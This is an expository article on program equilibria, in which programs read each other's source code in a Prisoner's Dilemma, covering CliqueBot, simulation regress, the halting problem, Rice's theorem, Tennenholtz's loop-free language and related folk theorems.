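# Computability limits on programs that read each other's source code: halting, loop-free languages and testable properties

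## Games played by programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and then chooses an action in an ordinary game, called the base game. The base game fixes the available actions and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Researchers in game theory and computer science use program games to study commitments that depend on one another, of the form "I will cooperate if you will".

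The base game here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each instead of 1.

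Suppose the players choose programs instead of actions. Let p(q) be the action that program p outputs when it receives the text of program q. If one player submits p and the other submits q, their actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. This is still a game, so the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs from which no player gains by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* introduced the term in 2004, though R. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had described games of this kind before.

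The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write each as a two-line Python function. If players could submit only these two programs, the game would be the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text equals its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other text, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the base game.

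Access to source code adds equilibria, but two DefectBots are still in equilibrium because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game, with each action replaced by the program that always plays it.

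### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, so it needs access to its own text. The rules of the game can supply it. Oesterheld assumes direct access for convenience, and Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword for it. But a program written in an ordinary language can obtain its own text even if the rules don't supply it.

A program can build a copy of its own text using two parts. The first part only stores a string s. The second part builds a new string consisting of the instruction "store s", with s in quotation marks, followed by s again without the quotation marks. If s is the text of the second part, the new string is the first part followed by the second, which is the whole program. Pasting the program's whole text into itself as a quotation doesn't work, because the quotation makes the program longer, and the longer program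 then needs a longer quotation.

A quine is a program that prints its own text. Instead of printing that text, the second part can compare it with the opponent's, provided that s also includes the instructions for the comparison. The general result is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem: for every program t with two inputs, there is a program p such that running p on any y gives the same result as running t on p's own text and y. CliqueBot is the p obtained when t is "cooperate if the two inputs are equal, otherwise defect". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) name this theorem as the tool for programs, and use its counterpart in logic, the diagonal lemma, for agents written as formulas of arithmetic.

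### The simulation regress

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one extra space, so a player might well prefer a program that responds to what the opponent does. The most direct way to find out what a program does is to run it. MirrorBot runs the opponent's program with MirrorBot's own text as input and outputs whatever action that program returns.

MirrorBot works well when only one player submits it. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. An opponent that halts earns 3 by cooperating with it and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is the best reply. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that MirrorBot would work if one player submitted it first and the other then chose a program in response.

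If both players submit MirrorBot, neither program ever outputs anything. Each starts by running MirrorBot on MirrorBot's text, which starts another such run, and so on without end. Each run must wait for the one inside it to return an action, so no run ever returns one. Two differently written programs that both follow MirrorBot's strategy get stuck in the same way.

If a program never outputs an action, the table gives no payoff, so the definition of the game has to cover this case. Tennenholtz avoids it by using a language in which every program halts, meaning that it finishes after finitely many steps. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoff undefined when programs fail to halt against each other, and when checking whether a player could gain by deviating, they consider only programs that halt against the others.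 A third option, which Oesterheld mentions, is to count a program that never outputs an action as having defected, in which case two MirrorBots would get 1 each.

This last rule makes every payoff well defined, but applying it requires establishing that a program that has not yet answered never will.

### Why no program can test for halting

Suppose there were a program H that takes the texts of two programs p and q, always halts, and correctly reports whether p halts when it receives q as its opponent. A player could then write a program G that takes an opponent's text q and runs H on the pair (q, q) to determine whether q halts against itself. If H reports that it does, G enters an endless loop. Otherwise, G cooperates.

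Suppose G plays against itself. If G halts, H reports "halts", so G loops forever. If G does not halt, H reports "does not halt", so G cooperates and halts. Both cases contradict the assumption that H is correct, so H cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program halts on a given input. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing shows that it is undecidable.

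If p halts on q, anyone can confirm it by running p on q and waiting. But no method also identifies, in finite time, every case in which p never halts. This makes the default rule hard to apply, because however long a referee has waited for a program to halt, the wait alone doesn't justify awarding the default. The payoffs are mathematically well defined, but no algorithm computes them for every pair of programs.

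### Rice's theorem and tests of behaviour

The useful questions for a player are usually about what its opponent will do, and the limit on answering them is much broader than the halting problem. A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on which inputs the program halts on and what it outputs for them. Rice (1953) proved what is now called Rice's theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its usual form, the theorem is that every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

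Take the property "cooperates with CooperateBot". CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it, so the theorem applies, and the reason is short enough to give in full. Suppose a program R could always tell from an opponent's text whether the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. Pick any program a and any input x, and write down a new program T:

1. Ignore the opponent's text and run a on x.
2. When that run finishes, cooperate.

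If a halts on x, then T cooperates with everyone, including CooperateBot. Otherwise, T never reaches its second step and cooperates with no one. Applying R to the text of T would therefore determine whether a halts on x. This requires writing T's text, which always takes finite time, but not running T. R would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same construction works for other behavioural properties. Replace the second step with "do whatever b does", where b is some program that has the property. (If a program that never halts also has the property, work with its negation instead.)

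Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice notes that special methods will exist for particular functions. For example, one can easily tell from CooperateBot's source code that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

If an opponent is sure to halt, we can test for the property just discussed by running the opponent on CooperateBot's text and looking at the result. Questions about all possible opponents are harder, even for programs that always halt. One such property is "defects against at least one opponent". For any program a and input x, we can build a program that runs a on x for as many steps as its opponent's text has characters, then defects if a has finished and cooperates if it has not. This program halts on every input, and it defects against some opponent exactly when a halts on x, because opponents' texts can be arbitrarily long. A general test for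 the property would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to work on programs that always halt. Rice proves a companion theorem along these lines for the sets of values produced by functions that are defined on every input.

These results are easily confused, and a solution to one problem can leave the others unsolved. The endless run between two MirrorBots is a fact about one pair of programs. It has a two-line proof, and a limit on the number of steps would end the run. The undecidability of halting concerns all pairs. Any single pair either halts or does not, often provably, and players can avoid the question by writing only in a language in which every program halts. Rice's theorem concerns what programs output. As the last example shows, guaranteeing that every program halts makes some tests of behaviour possible again, but not all.

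### Text and behaviour

These limits don't apply to tests like CliqueBot's, which check a textual property. A textual property is a property of a program's source code as a string, such as being identical to another string. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the deliberately silly example of whether the fifth character of the opponent's program is an "a". A program can check either property by scanning a finite text, whether or not the opponent would ever halt.

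Textual tests are weak because a program's text is a poor guide to its behavior. Filan describes a tournament of short JavaScript programs in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which programs looked for particular words and the winner, as he remembers it, contained such words but defected anyway. Textual tests can just as easily reject a program that would cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, objects that CliqueBot rejects an agent that behaves as it does but is formatted differently or written in another language, and argues that a better cooperator would respond to the opponent's behavior.

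When programs respond to each other's text, rewording a program can change its behaviour. For example, "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" state the same rule in different words. Each program compares the opponent's text with its own, so it cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against the other program. As Filan observes, the two therefore differ in behaviour as well as wording.

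Sometimes a designer can replace an undecidable question with a related one that a program can check. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run their opponents, and they need to know whether an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, so they check whether the opponent *reads* those numbers during the run, which can be observed as it happens. This test is stricter, since a program that reads a random number and then discards it still counts as having used it.

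### Halting on every input and halting within a set

Tennenholtz requires that programs written in any language richer than his reach an action regardless of the other players' programs. Duclaux and colleagues use a weaker condition. They call a set of programs mutually halting if each program in the set halts with an action when its opponent is any member of the set, including itself. The condition does not restrict what the programs do with texts from outside the set.

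Any set of programs that halt on every input is mutually halting, but a mutually halting set can also contain programs that fail to halt on some inputs. One example is the set of CooperateBot, DefectBot and ProbeBot, where ProbeBot runs its opponent on CooperateBot's text and copies the result. ProbeBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Against a copy of itself, ProbeBot runs the copy on CooperateBot's text, and the copy runs CooperateBot on that same text. CooperateBot cooperates, so the copy does too, and so does the original. Every pairing in the set therefore halts, but ProbeBot loops when its opponent is a program that does nothing but loop.

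The weaker condition allows programs that run their opponents to the end, although no such program can halt against every possible source text. But a player then cannot guarantee that a program halts by looking at that program alone, because halting depends on which other programs the rules admit.

Whether two programs are in equilibrium also depends on which other programs are allowed. When the only options are CooperateBot, DefectBot and ProbeBot, two ProbeBots get 3 each and are in equilibrium, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would still get 3 and one who switched to DefectBot would get 1. This changes if we add a fourth program that cooperates if the opponent's text is CooperateBot's and defects otherwise. The enlarged set is still mutually halting. But ProbeBot cooperates with the new program, because the new program cooperates with CooperateBot, while the new program defects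 against ProbeBot. ProbeBot gets 0 and the new program gets 4, so a player facing ProbeBot gains by switching to the new program, and two ProbeBots are no longer in equilibrium.

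## The loop-free language and why every program in it halts

ProbeBot halts against some opponents and loops against others, so nobody can tell from its text alone whether it will produce an action. Tennenholtz avoids this with a small programming language in which every program halts against every opponent. An appendix to his paper defines the language with a formal grammar, a finite list of rules for building programs. The grammar also specifies which programs a player may submit, giving the game the definite set of choices needed to analyze its equilibria.

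### The grammar

The grammar builds longer programs from shorter ones. In the table, p and q stand for programs, a for an action, c for a condition, and i and j for whole numbers.

| Form | Effect |
|---|---|
| (empty text) | Does nothing |
| `p q` or `{p q}` | Runs p, then q |
| `X(i,j) := a` | Stores the action a in the variable X(i,j) |
| `DO(a)` | Plays the action a and halts |
| `DO(X(i,j))` | Plays the action stored in X(i,j) and halts |
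| `IF c THEN p ELSE q` | Runs p if c holds, and q if it does not |
| `STOP` | Halts |

A semicolon only marks the end of a command. Braces group commands. Without them, `IF c THEN p ELSE q r` would be ambiguous, because r could belong to the ELSE branch or come after the whole IF command.

In this language, an action is a list of probabilities, one for each action of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (1,0) means cooperating with certainty, (0,1) means defecting with certainty, and (0.5,0.5) means choosing between them with a fair coin toss. When a run reaches a DO, the computer picks an action of the base game with the stated probabilities, and the run ends.

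A condition compares two items using = or ≠. Each item can be a program's text, a player's number, an action or a variable. P1 and P2 are the texts of player 1's and player 2's programs. MY PROGRAM is the text of the program it appears in, and MY INDEX is the number of the player who submitted that program.

The grammar has no command that repeats earlier commands, jumps to another place in the text or runs another program. A variable can only hold an action that the programmer has written out in full, so a program can't use variables to count.

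### Tracing a program

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is CliqueBot written in this language:

```
IF P1 = P2
THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

Suppose both players submit it. The computer runs player 1's copy as follows:

1. It evaluates the condition P1 = P2 by comparing the two texts character by character. It finds no difference, so the condition holds.
2. It goes to the THEN branch and reaches DO (1,0). Player 1 cooperates and the run ends.

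Player 2's copy runs the same way, so both players cooperate and earn 3. Neither run reaches the final STOP, because DO halts the program. Tennenholtz includes STOP only to make programs easier to read.

Now suppose player 2 switches to the one-line program `DO (0,1);`, which is DefectBot. The two texts differ at the first character ("I" versus "D"), so player 1's program takes the ELSE branch and defects. Player 2's program also defects, and both players earn 1.

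P1 and P2 refer to the players by number, so the condition means the same thing in both copies. The condition `MY PROGRAM = P2` would not work, because in player 2's copy both sides would refer to player 2's own text. The condition would then always hold, and player 2 would cooperate with everyone. Player 1 could then earn 4 by switching to DefectBot.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, calls programs in this language "loop-free" or "straight-line". The second name is misleading, because a straight-line program normally has no branches either, and CliqueBot has two. Without IF, a program could only store actions and then play one of them, so it could never respond to the opponent's text, and players would in effect be choosing actions in the base game again.

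### Why every program halts

Tennenholtz says that programs in this language trivially halt because they contain no loops. The full argument is a short induction on the grammar, which shows that a run never executes more commands than the program contains, counting each assignment, DO, STOP and IF as one command.

- The empty program contains no commands and executes none.
- A program that consists of a single assignment, DO or STOP contains one command and executes one.
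- Suppose the claim holds for p and for q. A run of `p q` executes the commands of p and then, unless p has already halted the run, those of q. The total is at most the number of commands in p plus the number in q.
- Under the same assumption, a run of `IF c THEN p ELSE q` executes the IF command and then either p or q, but never both. The total is again at most the number of commands in the text.

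Every program is built by applying these rules finitely many times, so the claim holds for all of them. CliqueBot, for example, contains four commands and executes two.

We also need every command to end. An assignment only copies an action from the program's text. A comparison of two texts moves along both until it finds a difference or reaches the end of one. The grammar also allows odd comparisons, such as between a program's text and a player's number, or with a variable that has no value. Any fixed rule for these cases, such as treating the two items as unequal, lets the comparison end at once.

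The grammar describes an action as a list of probabilities, which are real numbers and can have infinitely many digits. A program containing such a number would have no finite text, and comparing two such numbers might never end. Tennenholtz notes in a footnote that a real machine stores probabilities only to some finite precision, for example k binary digits. Programs then have finite texts, and the computer can carry out any DO with k tosses of a fair coin.

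Together these facts show that every program halts and also limit how long it can run. If a program contains m commands and no text in the game is longer than L characters, the number of steps in a run is at most roughly proportional to m times L. Anyone can therefore work out a time limit before the run starts. The limit depends on the length of the opponent's text but not on the opponent's behaviour, because the program only reads that text and never runs it.

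### From halting to choosing an action

A program can halt without choosing an action. `STOP;` never chooses one, and `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0); ELSE;` chooses one only against an exact copy of itself, because its ELSE branch is empty. The command `DO (X(1,1));` specifies no action if X(1,1) has no value, and `DO (0.7,0.7);` does not describe a probability distribution. In all these cases the payoff table has no entry for the outcome, just as when a program runs forever.

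Tennenholtz therefore admits a program only if it determines a valid action whatever programs the other players submit. He proposes checking that every branch leads to a DO, and that this DO has either a valid action or a variable that already holds one. The check can work as follows:

1. Treat each IF as if it could go either way, and list all the paths through the program. A program with b IF commands has at most 2^b paths.
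2. Follow each path from the start, keeping a record of which variables have values.
3. Accept the path if it reaches a DO with a valid action before it reaches a STOP or the end of the text.
4. Accept the program if every path passes.

Whether every branch of a program leads to a valid DO is decidable, because the check uses only the program's own text and always ends. CliqueBot, for example, has two paths, and each leads to a DO with a valid action.

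The grammar as written allows only whole numbers inside a variable's brackets, but a longer program in Tennenholtz's paper, which he uses to show which payoffs program equilibria can achieve, contains variables such as X(1, MY INDEX). The obvious repair is to replace MY INDEX with the number it stands for and repeat the check for each player's number.

The check is slightly stricter than the requirement it enforces. The program `IF MY PROGRAM = MY PROGRAM THEN DO (1,0); ELSE STOP;` meets the requirement, because its condition always holds and so it cooperates with everyone. But the check rejects it because the ELSE branch has no DO. This restricts the player very little, since replacing STOP with DO (0,1) produces a program that passes and behaves identically.

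Players might still submit invalid programs, so the game needs payoffs for them. Tennenholtz treats every invalid submission as a single special program called *false*. A player who submits it gets a very low payoff, and all players with valid programs get a very high one. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs of −1 and 5 would be enough. A valid program earns at least 0 against another valid program and 5 against an invalid one, while an invalid program always earns −1. Nobody therefore gains by switching to an invalid program, and no equilibrium contains one.

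This penalty works well because the check depends only on the player's own text. No opponent can make a valid program fail.

### Two loop-free programs that never answer

According to Fortnow, Tennenholtz limits players to loop-free programs to avoid an infinite regress in which each program simulates the other. A ban on loops is not enough to prevent this. Suppose we add one command to the language. `X(i,j) := RUN(P2)` runs player 2's program in the current game and stores the action that it plays, and `RUN(P1)` does the same for player 1's program. Now let the players submit these two programs:

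- Player 1: `X(1,1) := RUN(P2); DO (X(1,1));`
- Player 2: `X(1,1) := RUN(P1); DO (X(1,1));`

Both are versions of MirrorBot. Neither contains a loop or even a branch, and both pass the check for a DO, since X(1,1) appears to receive a value before the program uses it. But they fall into the same infinite regress as two MirrorBots, and no run reaches its second command.

With RUN, the halting proof fails at the step that requires every command to end. The induction derives a limit for each program from the limits for its shorter parts, but the opponent's program is not one of those parts and may be any length. RUN allows recursion through the opponent's program, even though neither program calls itself directly. The computer still only moves forward through the text within each run, but the number of runs has no limit.

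Tennenholtz takes his basic idea from John von Neumann, who described a computer program as both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's language lets a program read its opponent but not run it. The guarantee that every program halts depends on this restriction as much as on the absence of loops.

Duclaux and colleagues include a simulation command in their formal language, so they can no longer infer from a program's form that it halts. The procedure that runs their programs takes an explicit allowance, called fuel, and a program counts as playing an action if it produces that action with some finite amount of fuel. They use MirrorBot only as a test case inside another program, and it is not one of the twelve programs whose games they analyse.

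### The loop inside the equals sign

The computer does execute loops when it runs Tennenholtz's programs, because it compares two texts by repeating the same step for each character. The programmer writes only the command = and doesn't have to write the loop.

CliqueBot needs a built-in comparison of this kind. Suppose the language could only compare single characters, as in "the 17th character of P1 equals the 17th character of P2". Each such condition takes more than one character to write, so a program of L characters contains fewer than L conditions. Without loops, a run evaluates each condition at most once. At least one of the program's L characters therefore goes unchecked, and the program cannot distinguish an exact copy of itself from a text that differs only in that character.

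"Loop-free" describes what players can write, since = itself contains a loop. That loop always halts because the lengths of the two texts being compared set a maximum number of repetitions before the loop begins, and nothing a player writes can raise that maximum.

### Checking programs in other languages

Tennenholtz says that this simplified language loses no generality. In a footnote, he adds that players could use another language if the rules require every program to reach a DO regardless of the other players' programs, and he calls this solution straightforward. The rule is easy to state but raises two problems.

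One question is what "regardless of the other players' programs" covers. If it covers every possible program, ProbeBot breaks the rule, as does any other program that runs its opponent to the end. TrapBot shows why the rule might need to be this strict. It loops forever if its opponent's text is CooperateBot's and defects otherwise. ProbeBot runs TrapBot on CooperateBot's text and so never halts, while TrapBot halts and defects. If the rules penalised only programs that fail in the actual game, and gave their opponents a bonus of 5, TrapBot would earn that bonus against ProbeBot. The strict rule rejects both programs in advance, since TrapBot fails against CooperateBot.

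If the rule instead covers only admitted programs, it requires them to form a mutually halting set but does not determine which one. CooperateBot, DefectBot and ProbeBot form such a set, and so do DefectBot and TrapBot. No such set can contain both ProbeBot and TrapBot, so whoever runs the game would have to choose between them.

The other problem is that no referee can correctly apply the strict rule to every submission written in a general-purpose language, which can express any computation. The program T from the discussion of Rice's theorem ignores its opponent, runs some program a on an input x, and then cooperates. T obeys the rule exactly when a halts on x, so a referee who could always tell whether a submission obeys the rule could solve the halting problem.

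Patience doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no procedure can eventually confirm every program that answers on all inputs, and that none can eventually confirm every program that fails to. We can see both halves in the program game:

- **Confirming valid programs.** Take the earlier program that runs a on x for as many steps as its opponent's text has characters, and make it loop forever, instead of defecting, if a has finished by then. The new program obeys the rule exactly when a never halts on x. A referee who could eventually confirm every valid program could therefore confirm every case in which a program never halts, which is impossible.
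- **Confirming invalid programs.** T breaks the rule exactly when a never halts on x. Eventually confirming every invalid program is therefore impossible for the same reason.

This makes the strict rule harder to apply than the rule Oesterheld mentions, which counts a program that never answers as having defected. Under that rule, a referee only has to consider the programs that actually play each other, and if both halt, running them is enough. The strict rule concerns every possible opponent, so no number of test games can show that a program obeys it.

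The problem affects program games that people actually run. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) have large language models write the players' programs in Python, a general-purpose language with loops and recursion. An organiser who wanted to enforce Tennenholtz's rule there would have to settle for a stricter one, such as requiring a computer-checkable proof that the program always reaches an action, or banning loops, recursion and any command that runs the opponent. Either rule would exclude every program that might run forever, but also some that always answer. Fortnow drops the requirement, admitting any program and reducing a player's payoff according to the computing time used.

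Tennenholtz's claim about generality holds for his result on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two CliqueBots remain in equilibrium in a general-purpose language, provided a player who fails to answer gets a payoff of at most 3. This is true whether or not a referee can check the other programs that players might have submitted.

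## What a loop-free program can test about its opponent

A loop-free program has access to its opponent's whole text but can do very little with it. The text affects a run only through conditions, and a condition only compares two items. With two players, the possible comparisons are:

- Two program texts. Player 1's program can refer to P1, P2 and MY PROGRAM, but MY PROGRAM is the same text as P1. The only comparison whose result can vary is P1 = P2, and the same goes for player 2's program.
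- Two player numbers. A condition such as `MY INDEX = 1` only establishes the program's seat, meaning whether player 1 or player 2 submitted it.
- Two actions. Both stand in the program's own text, so the result never changes.
- A variable and an action, or two variables. A variable holds an action from the program's own text. Which action it holds depends on the assignments that the run has executed, and so on the results of earlier conditions.
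- Two items of different kinds, such as a text and an action. A fixed rule settles these.

A program's choice therefore depends only on its seat and on whether the two texts are equal. If we fix the seat and leave out randomised actions, a program can behave in only four ways in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Behaviour | Against an exact copy | Against any other text |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
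| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Cooperate if equal (CliqueBot) | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperate if different | Defect | Cooperate |

A loop-free program treats all opponents alike, except possibly an exact copy of itself. Randomised actions don't change this, because they only replace each entry in the table with a probability of cooperating.

Two differently worded versions of "cooperate if different" cooperate with each other and earn 3 each. They are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 4.

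With three players, a program can test which of the three texts are the same. There are five possibilities: all three are equal, all three differ, or exactly one of the three pairs matches. For a fixed seat and two actions, this gives 2^5 = 32 behaviours. Player 1's program can now also test whether players 2 and 3 submitted the same program, a comparison that doesn't involve its own text, but it still can't test what that program does.

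### Questions the language cannot express

No loop-free program can cooperate with every opponent that cooperates with it and defect against every opponent that defects. Suppose some program p did. Take one program that always cooperates and one that always defects, adding extra STOP commands if necessary so that neither has the same text as p. Then p would have to cooperate with the first and defect against the second. But p must respond to both in the same way, because both texts differ from its own.

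A loop-free program can't recognise a particular opponent either. The grammar has names for the texts the players submitted but no way to quote one, so a programmer can't write "if P2 is `DO (1,0);`". This means that TrapBot has no loop-free version, and neither does the earlier program that exploited ProbeBot by cooperating only when its opponent's text was CooperateBot's.

A loop-free program would still always halt if it could compare its opponent's text with a quoted text. That comparison takes a limited number of steps, as does comparing the opponent's text with the program's own. Tennenholtz's grammar leaves quotation out, and his results don't depend on it.

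### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

The restriction lets us find out everything a program does by listing cases. With two players there are four cases, because the program can be in either seat and the two programs' texts can be equal or different. In each case, we follow the program through its conditions and write down the action it reaches. Two programs follow the same rule exactly when they reach the same action in all four cases.

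Following the same rule is not the same as acting alike against every opponent, since two wordings of CliqueBot each cooperate only with their own copies. This stricter kind of equivalence is also decidable. Fix a seat and take two programs, p and q, with different texts. Let p play e against its own copy and d against everyone else, and let q play e′ and d′ in the same way. There are three kinds of opponent to check:

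1. Against any third program, p plays d and q plays d′.
2. Against p, program p plays e and q plays d′.
3. Against q, program p plays d and q plays e′.

The two programs agree in all three cases only if d, d′, e and e′ are the same action. So two programs with different source code act alike against every opponent only if both always play the same fixed action.

No algorithm can decide whether a general program defects against at least one opponent, even if the program always halts, but for a loop-free program we only need to look for "defect" among its cases.

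Equivalence is decidable in Tennenholtz's language because its conditions can test so little. The absence of loops alone would not guarantee this. Ibarra and Moran (1983), in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs*, consider programs that do arithmetic without loops or branches. If the programs only add, subtract and multiply, we can decide whether two of them are equivalent by rewriting each as a polynomial and comparing the polynomials, though this may take exponential time. But if the programs can also divide, take whole numbers as inputs, and may divide by zero on some of them, no algorithm can decide whether a program outputs zero for every input.

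### CliqueBot's equilibrium

The language's only test of the opponent, P1 = P2, is enough for cooperation. Tennenholtz proves that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let a be the payoff for mutual cooperation, b for cooperating with a defector, c for defecting on a cooperator, and d for mutual defection, so that c > a > d > b.

The earlier argument for our payoffs also applies here. Two CliqueBots each earn a. If one player switches to any other text, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched earns at most d, which is less than a.

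The argument does not depend on the temptation payoff c, which is 4 in our table. Two CliqueBots would still be in equilibrium if c were a million, because a player who switches to another program never meets a cooperator.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable by opponents outside the equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot meets this definition because it cooperates only with its exact copy, which also cooperates.

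### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem describes the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where a player who deviates in one round faces punishment in later rounds. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for program games, in which the players act only once and punishment is triggered by a difference between the programs' texts instead of a past deviation.

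The theorem depends on how severely the other players can punish someone. Player i's threat point is

v_i = min over s of max over a of u_i(a, s).

Here s is the other players' actions, which each of them may randomise independently, a is an action of player i, and u_i is player i's expected payoff. The other players choose s to minimise i's payoff from its best reply. In our Prisoner's Dilemma each threat point is 1, because a player facing a defector can get 1 by defecting.

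A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by randomising independently. It is individually rational if each player's payoff is at least that player's threat point. By the theorem, a list of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational.

To prove that every such list is possible, pick target actions that produce it. Also pick, for each player i, actions with which the others can hold i to v_i. All players then submit the same program, which works as follows:

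1. Store the target actions and the punishments in variables.
2. Compare MY PROGRAM with each other player's text in turn.
3. If player i's text differs, play this player's part of the punishment for i.
4. If no text differs, play this player's part of the target.

MY INDEX lets the same program text give different players different actions. If everyone submits this program, all the texts match and all players carry out the target. If player i alone submits something else, every other player's program detects that only i's text differs, so they all punish i. Player i then gets at most v_i, which is no more than the target payoff.

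Tennenholtz spells out only this half of the proof. The converse follows from how little loop-free programs can test. Equilibrium payoffs are feasible because the programs randomise independently. If player i got less than v_i in some equilibrium, player i could switch to a program that always plays some action a, with enough extra STOP commands to make its text different from all the others. The other programs can only detect which texts coincide, so their response is the same whatever a is. Player i can choose the a that does best against that response, which earns at least v_i by the definition of the threat point. Player i would gain by switching, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

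For an example in numbers, let the target be that player 1 cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.75. Player 1 earns 3 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 2.25 on average, and player 2 earns 3 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.25. Both payoffs are above 1. With only two players, the program can be short:

```
IF P1 = P2
THEN {IF MY INDEX = 1
      THEN DO (1,0);
      ELSE DO (0.75,0.25);}
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
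```

If player 1 could defect without changing player 2's behaviour, the average payoff would rise from 2.25 to 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.25. But player 1 can only defect by submitting a different text, and player 2's program then defects, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1.

The theorem permits even more lopsided equilibria. If player 2 cooperates with probability 1/3, player 1 earns exactly 1 and player 2 earns about 3.67. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so the theorem can be used to find which outcomes are possible, but not to predict which one the players will reach.

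### Punishing without predicting

The programs in these proofs detect a deviator by checking whether its text is different, which takes a limited number of steps. They don't have to predict what the deviator will do, which would raise undecidable questions, because a threat point already allows for the deviator's best reply. The punishment therefore limits the deviator's payoff whatever its program plays.

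Predicting a deviator's action would allow harsher punishments. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by choosing at random, but could hold player 1 to 0 by learning player 1's choice first. Fortnow's programs run a deviator's program and then choose the action that is worst for the deviator, so Fortnow has to deal with programs that never halt.

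### The cost of exact equality

A test for exact equality also rejects opponents that differ only in harmless ways. An added space lowers each player's payoff from 3 to 1, and so does a change of programming language, such as from C++ to Python in an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Oesterheld compares CliqueBot with four other programs that cooperate with their own copies. With suitable settings, those four cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

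The players therefore have to agree on an exact text. Suppose there are k equally natural ways to write CliqueBot and each player picks one at random. They match with probability 1/k, so each earns 1 + 2/k on average, which is 2 for two wordings and 1.2 for ten. In the folk theorem, the players must also agree on a target.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the same problem with a real estate office that stocks many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller choosing the same contract without communicating, but fairly likely if the two can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. This is a reasonable defence of CliqueBot for players who can exchange a file beforehand, but it doesn't help programs whose writers have never been in contact.

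### Independent randomisation

Tennenholtz's theorem also leaves out some payoffs that both players would prefer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's threat point is 2. If the players tossed one coin to decide who fights, each would get 5 on average. But Tennenholtz's programs each toss their own coin, so sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each relinquishes with probability p, each earns (1 − p)(2 + 8p) on average. This is highest at p = 3/8, where it equals 3.125. Unequal probabilities would give the players unequal payoffs, so 3.125 is the highest equal payoff they can get.

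Strategies are correlated when the players' random choices depend on each other, as when both use the same coin flip. Cooper and colleagues state Tennenholtz's theorem for payoffs that are feasible "without correlation".

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues get correlated outcomes without a shared coin. In their model, players choose commitment devices instead of programs. A device is a mathematical object that assigns an action to every device the opponent might choose, so halting isn't an issue. Players can also choose an action in the base game without committing.

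The device in their proof has three parts: a joint plan x, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action s. The plan gives a probability for each pair of actions. If the two players' plans differ, each device plays its fallback action. If the plans are the same, the devices do the following:

1. Add the two numbers r1 and r2 and keep only the part after the decimal point.
2. Use the result to pick a pair of actions with the probabilities in the plan.
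3. Play that pair.

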